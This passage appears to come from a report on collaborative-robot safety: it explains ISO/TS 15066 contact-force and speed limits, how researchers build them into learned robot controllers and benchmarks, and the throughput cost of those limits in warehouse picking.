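A robot that adjusts its speed to the person nearby must also recognise which part of the body it might hit. Suppose the light arm is moving at 1.32 metres per second, a speed chosen for contact with forearms only, and strikes a face. The model gives a force of about 570 N, nearly nine times the face limit. If this happened in one in 20 of the fleet's 80 yearly contacts, there would be four such blows a year. The operator could prevent them by always applying the face limit, but the arm would then have to move considerably more slowly.

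### Building the limits into learned robots

Researchers have begun to use ISO/TS 15066 to define unsafe behaviour for robots controlled by learned models. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive three rules from the standard. A robot holding a dangerous tool must keep a minimum distance from people; the gripper and nearby objects must stay below set speeds; and the robot must not touch anything on a forbidden list. They grade violations as critical, dangerous or risky and provide over 2,400 recorded sequences for training and testing.

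These rules distinguish dangerous actions from merely failed ones, which most robot benchmarks don't do. But they leave out the force table, so a robot could obey all three while squeezing a permitted object, such as a box, against someone's hand.

Other researchers put the limit in the controller, so it applies whatever the learned model does. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) describes a controller that gives the robot an energy budget. Commands that add energy to the arm draw on the budget, and the software alters any command that would exceed it. Zanella and colleagues describe a robot that learned by trial and error under a similar budget, which can apply during training as well as afterwards. They add that capping total energy isn't enough, because a robot can release a permitted amount in one sudden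 movement.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try to recover some speed by making an arm respond to contact as if it were lighter. In simulations, their controller let the arm move faster within the limits. But the arm's actual mass is unchanged, so the benefit depends on the controller reacting correctly during the impact.

In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose a safety margin for learned robots:

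margin = 1 − (contact force / permitted force)

A force of 120 N on a clamped forearm gives a margin of 0.25, and 200 N gives −0.25. Because the robot can't predict the force exactly, it would estimate a cautious lower bound on the margin for each action. It would act only if the bound were above zero, and otherwise switch to a fallback such as stopping. In validation trials, the true margin would be allowed to fall below the bound no more than a chosen share of the time, so choosing that share means setting a failure-rate target.

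Pagliarani and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees are only as reliable as the models of contact and injury behind them. They also warn against relying on a filter that corrects the learned model's commands at the last moment, because by then no safe command may remain.

### What contact limits buy and what they cost

The strongest argument for contact limits is that an installer can check them before the first shift. The example fleet would need 68 injury-free days to show that it matches the human rate of days-away cases, and 45 years to show the same for deaths. There is good reason to expect few deaths from being hit by a light arm that can't move fast or push hard, but no trial of one fleet could show this. Contact limits also don't require choosing which human workers to compare the robot with.

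The main drawback of contact force limits is that they slow the robot down. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot which recognises low-risk contacts can move more than ten times as fast as one that treats every contact as a clamped face. At 200 picks an hour, each of the example robots has 18 seconds per pick. Reaching a metre into a shelf and back would take 20 seconds at the clamped-face limit of 0.10 metres per second, so the robot could not keep up even if gripping took no time. The same movement would take 1.5 seconds at the forearm limit of 1.32 metres per second.

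A 3-kilogram payload lowers the light arm's speed limit for forearm contact by about 5% if the person is free to recoil and 19% if they are clamped. A larger, rounder contact surface can restore some of the lost speed where the pressure limit is tighter than the force limit.

Contact force limits suit a light arm at a workbench better than a fleet of robots that carries boxes through aisles. In the German warehouse figures, falling objects caused slightly more accidents than trapping and crushing did. A robot that stayed within the contact limits could still drop a box on someone, trip them or set a pace that strains their back, so those injuries still need a target rate.
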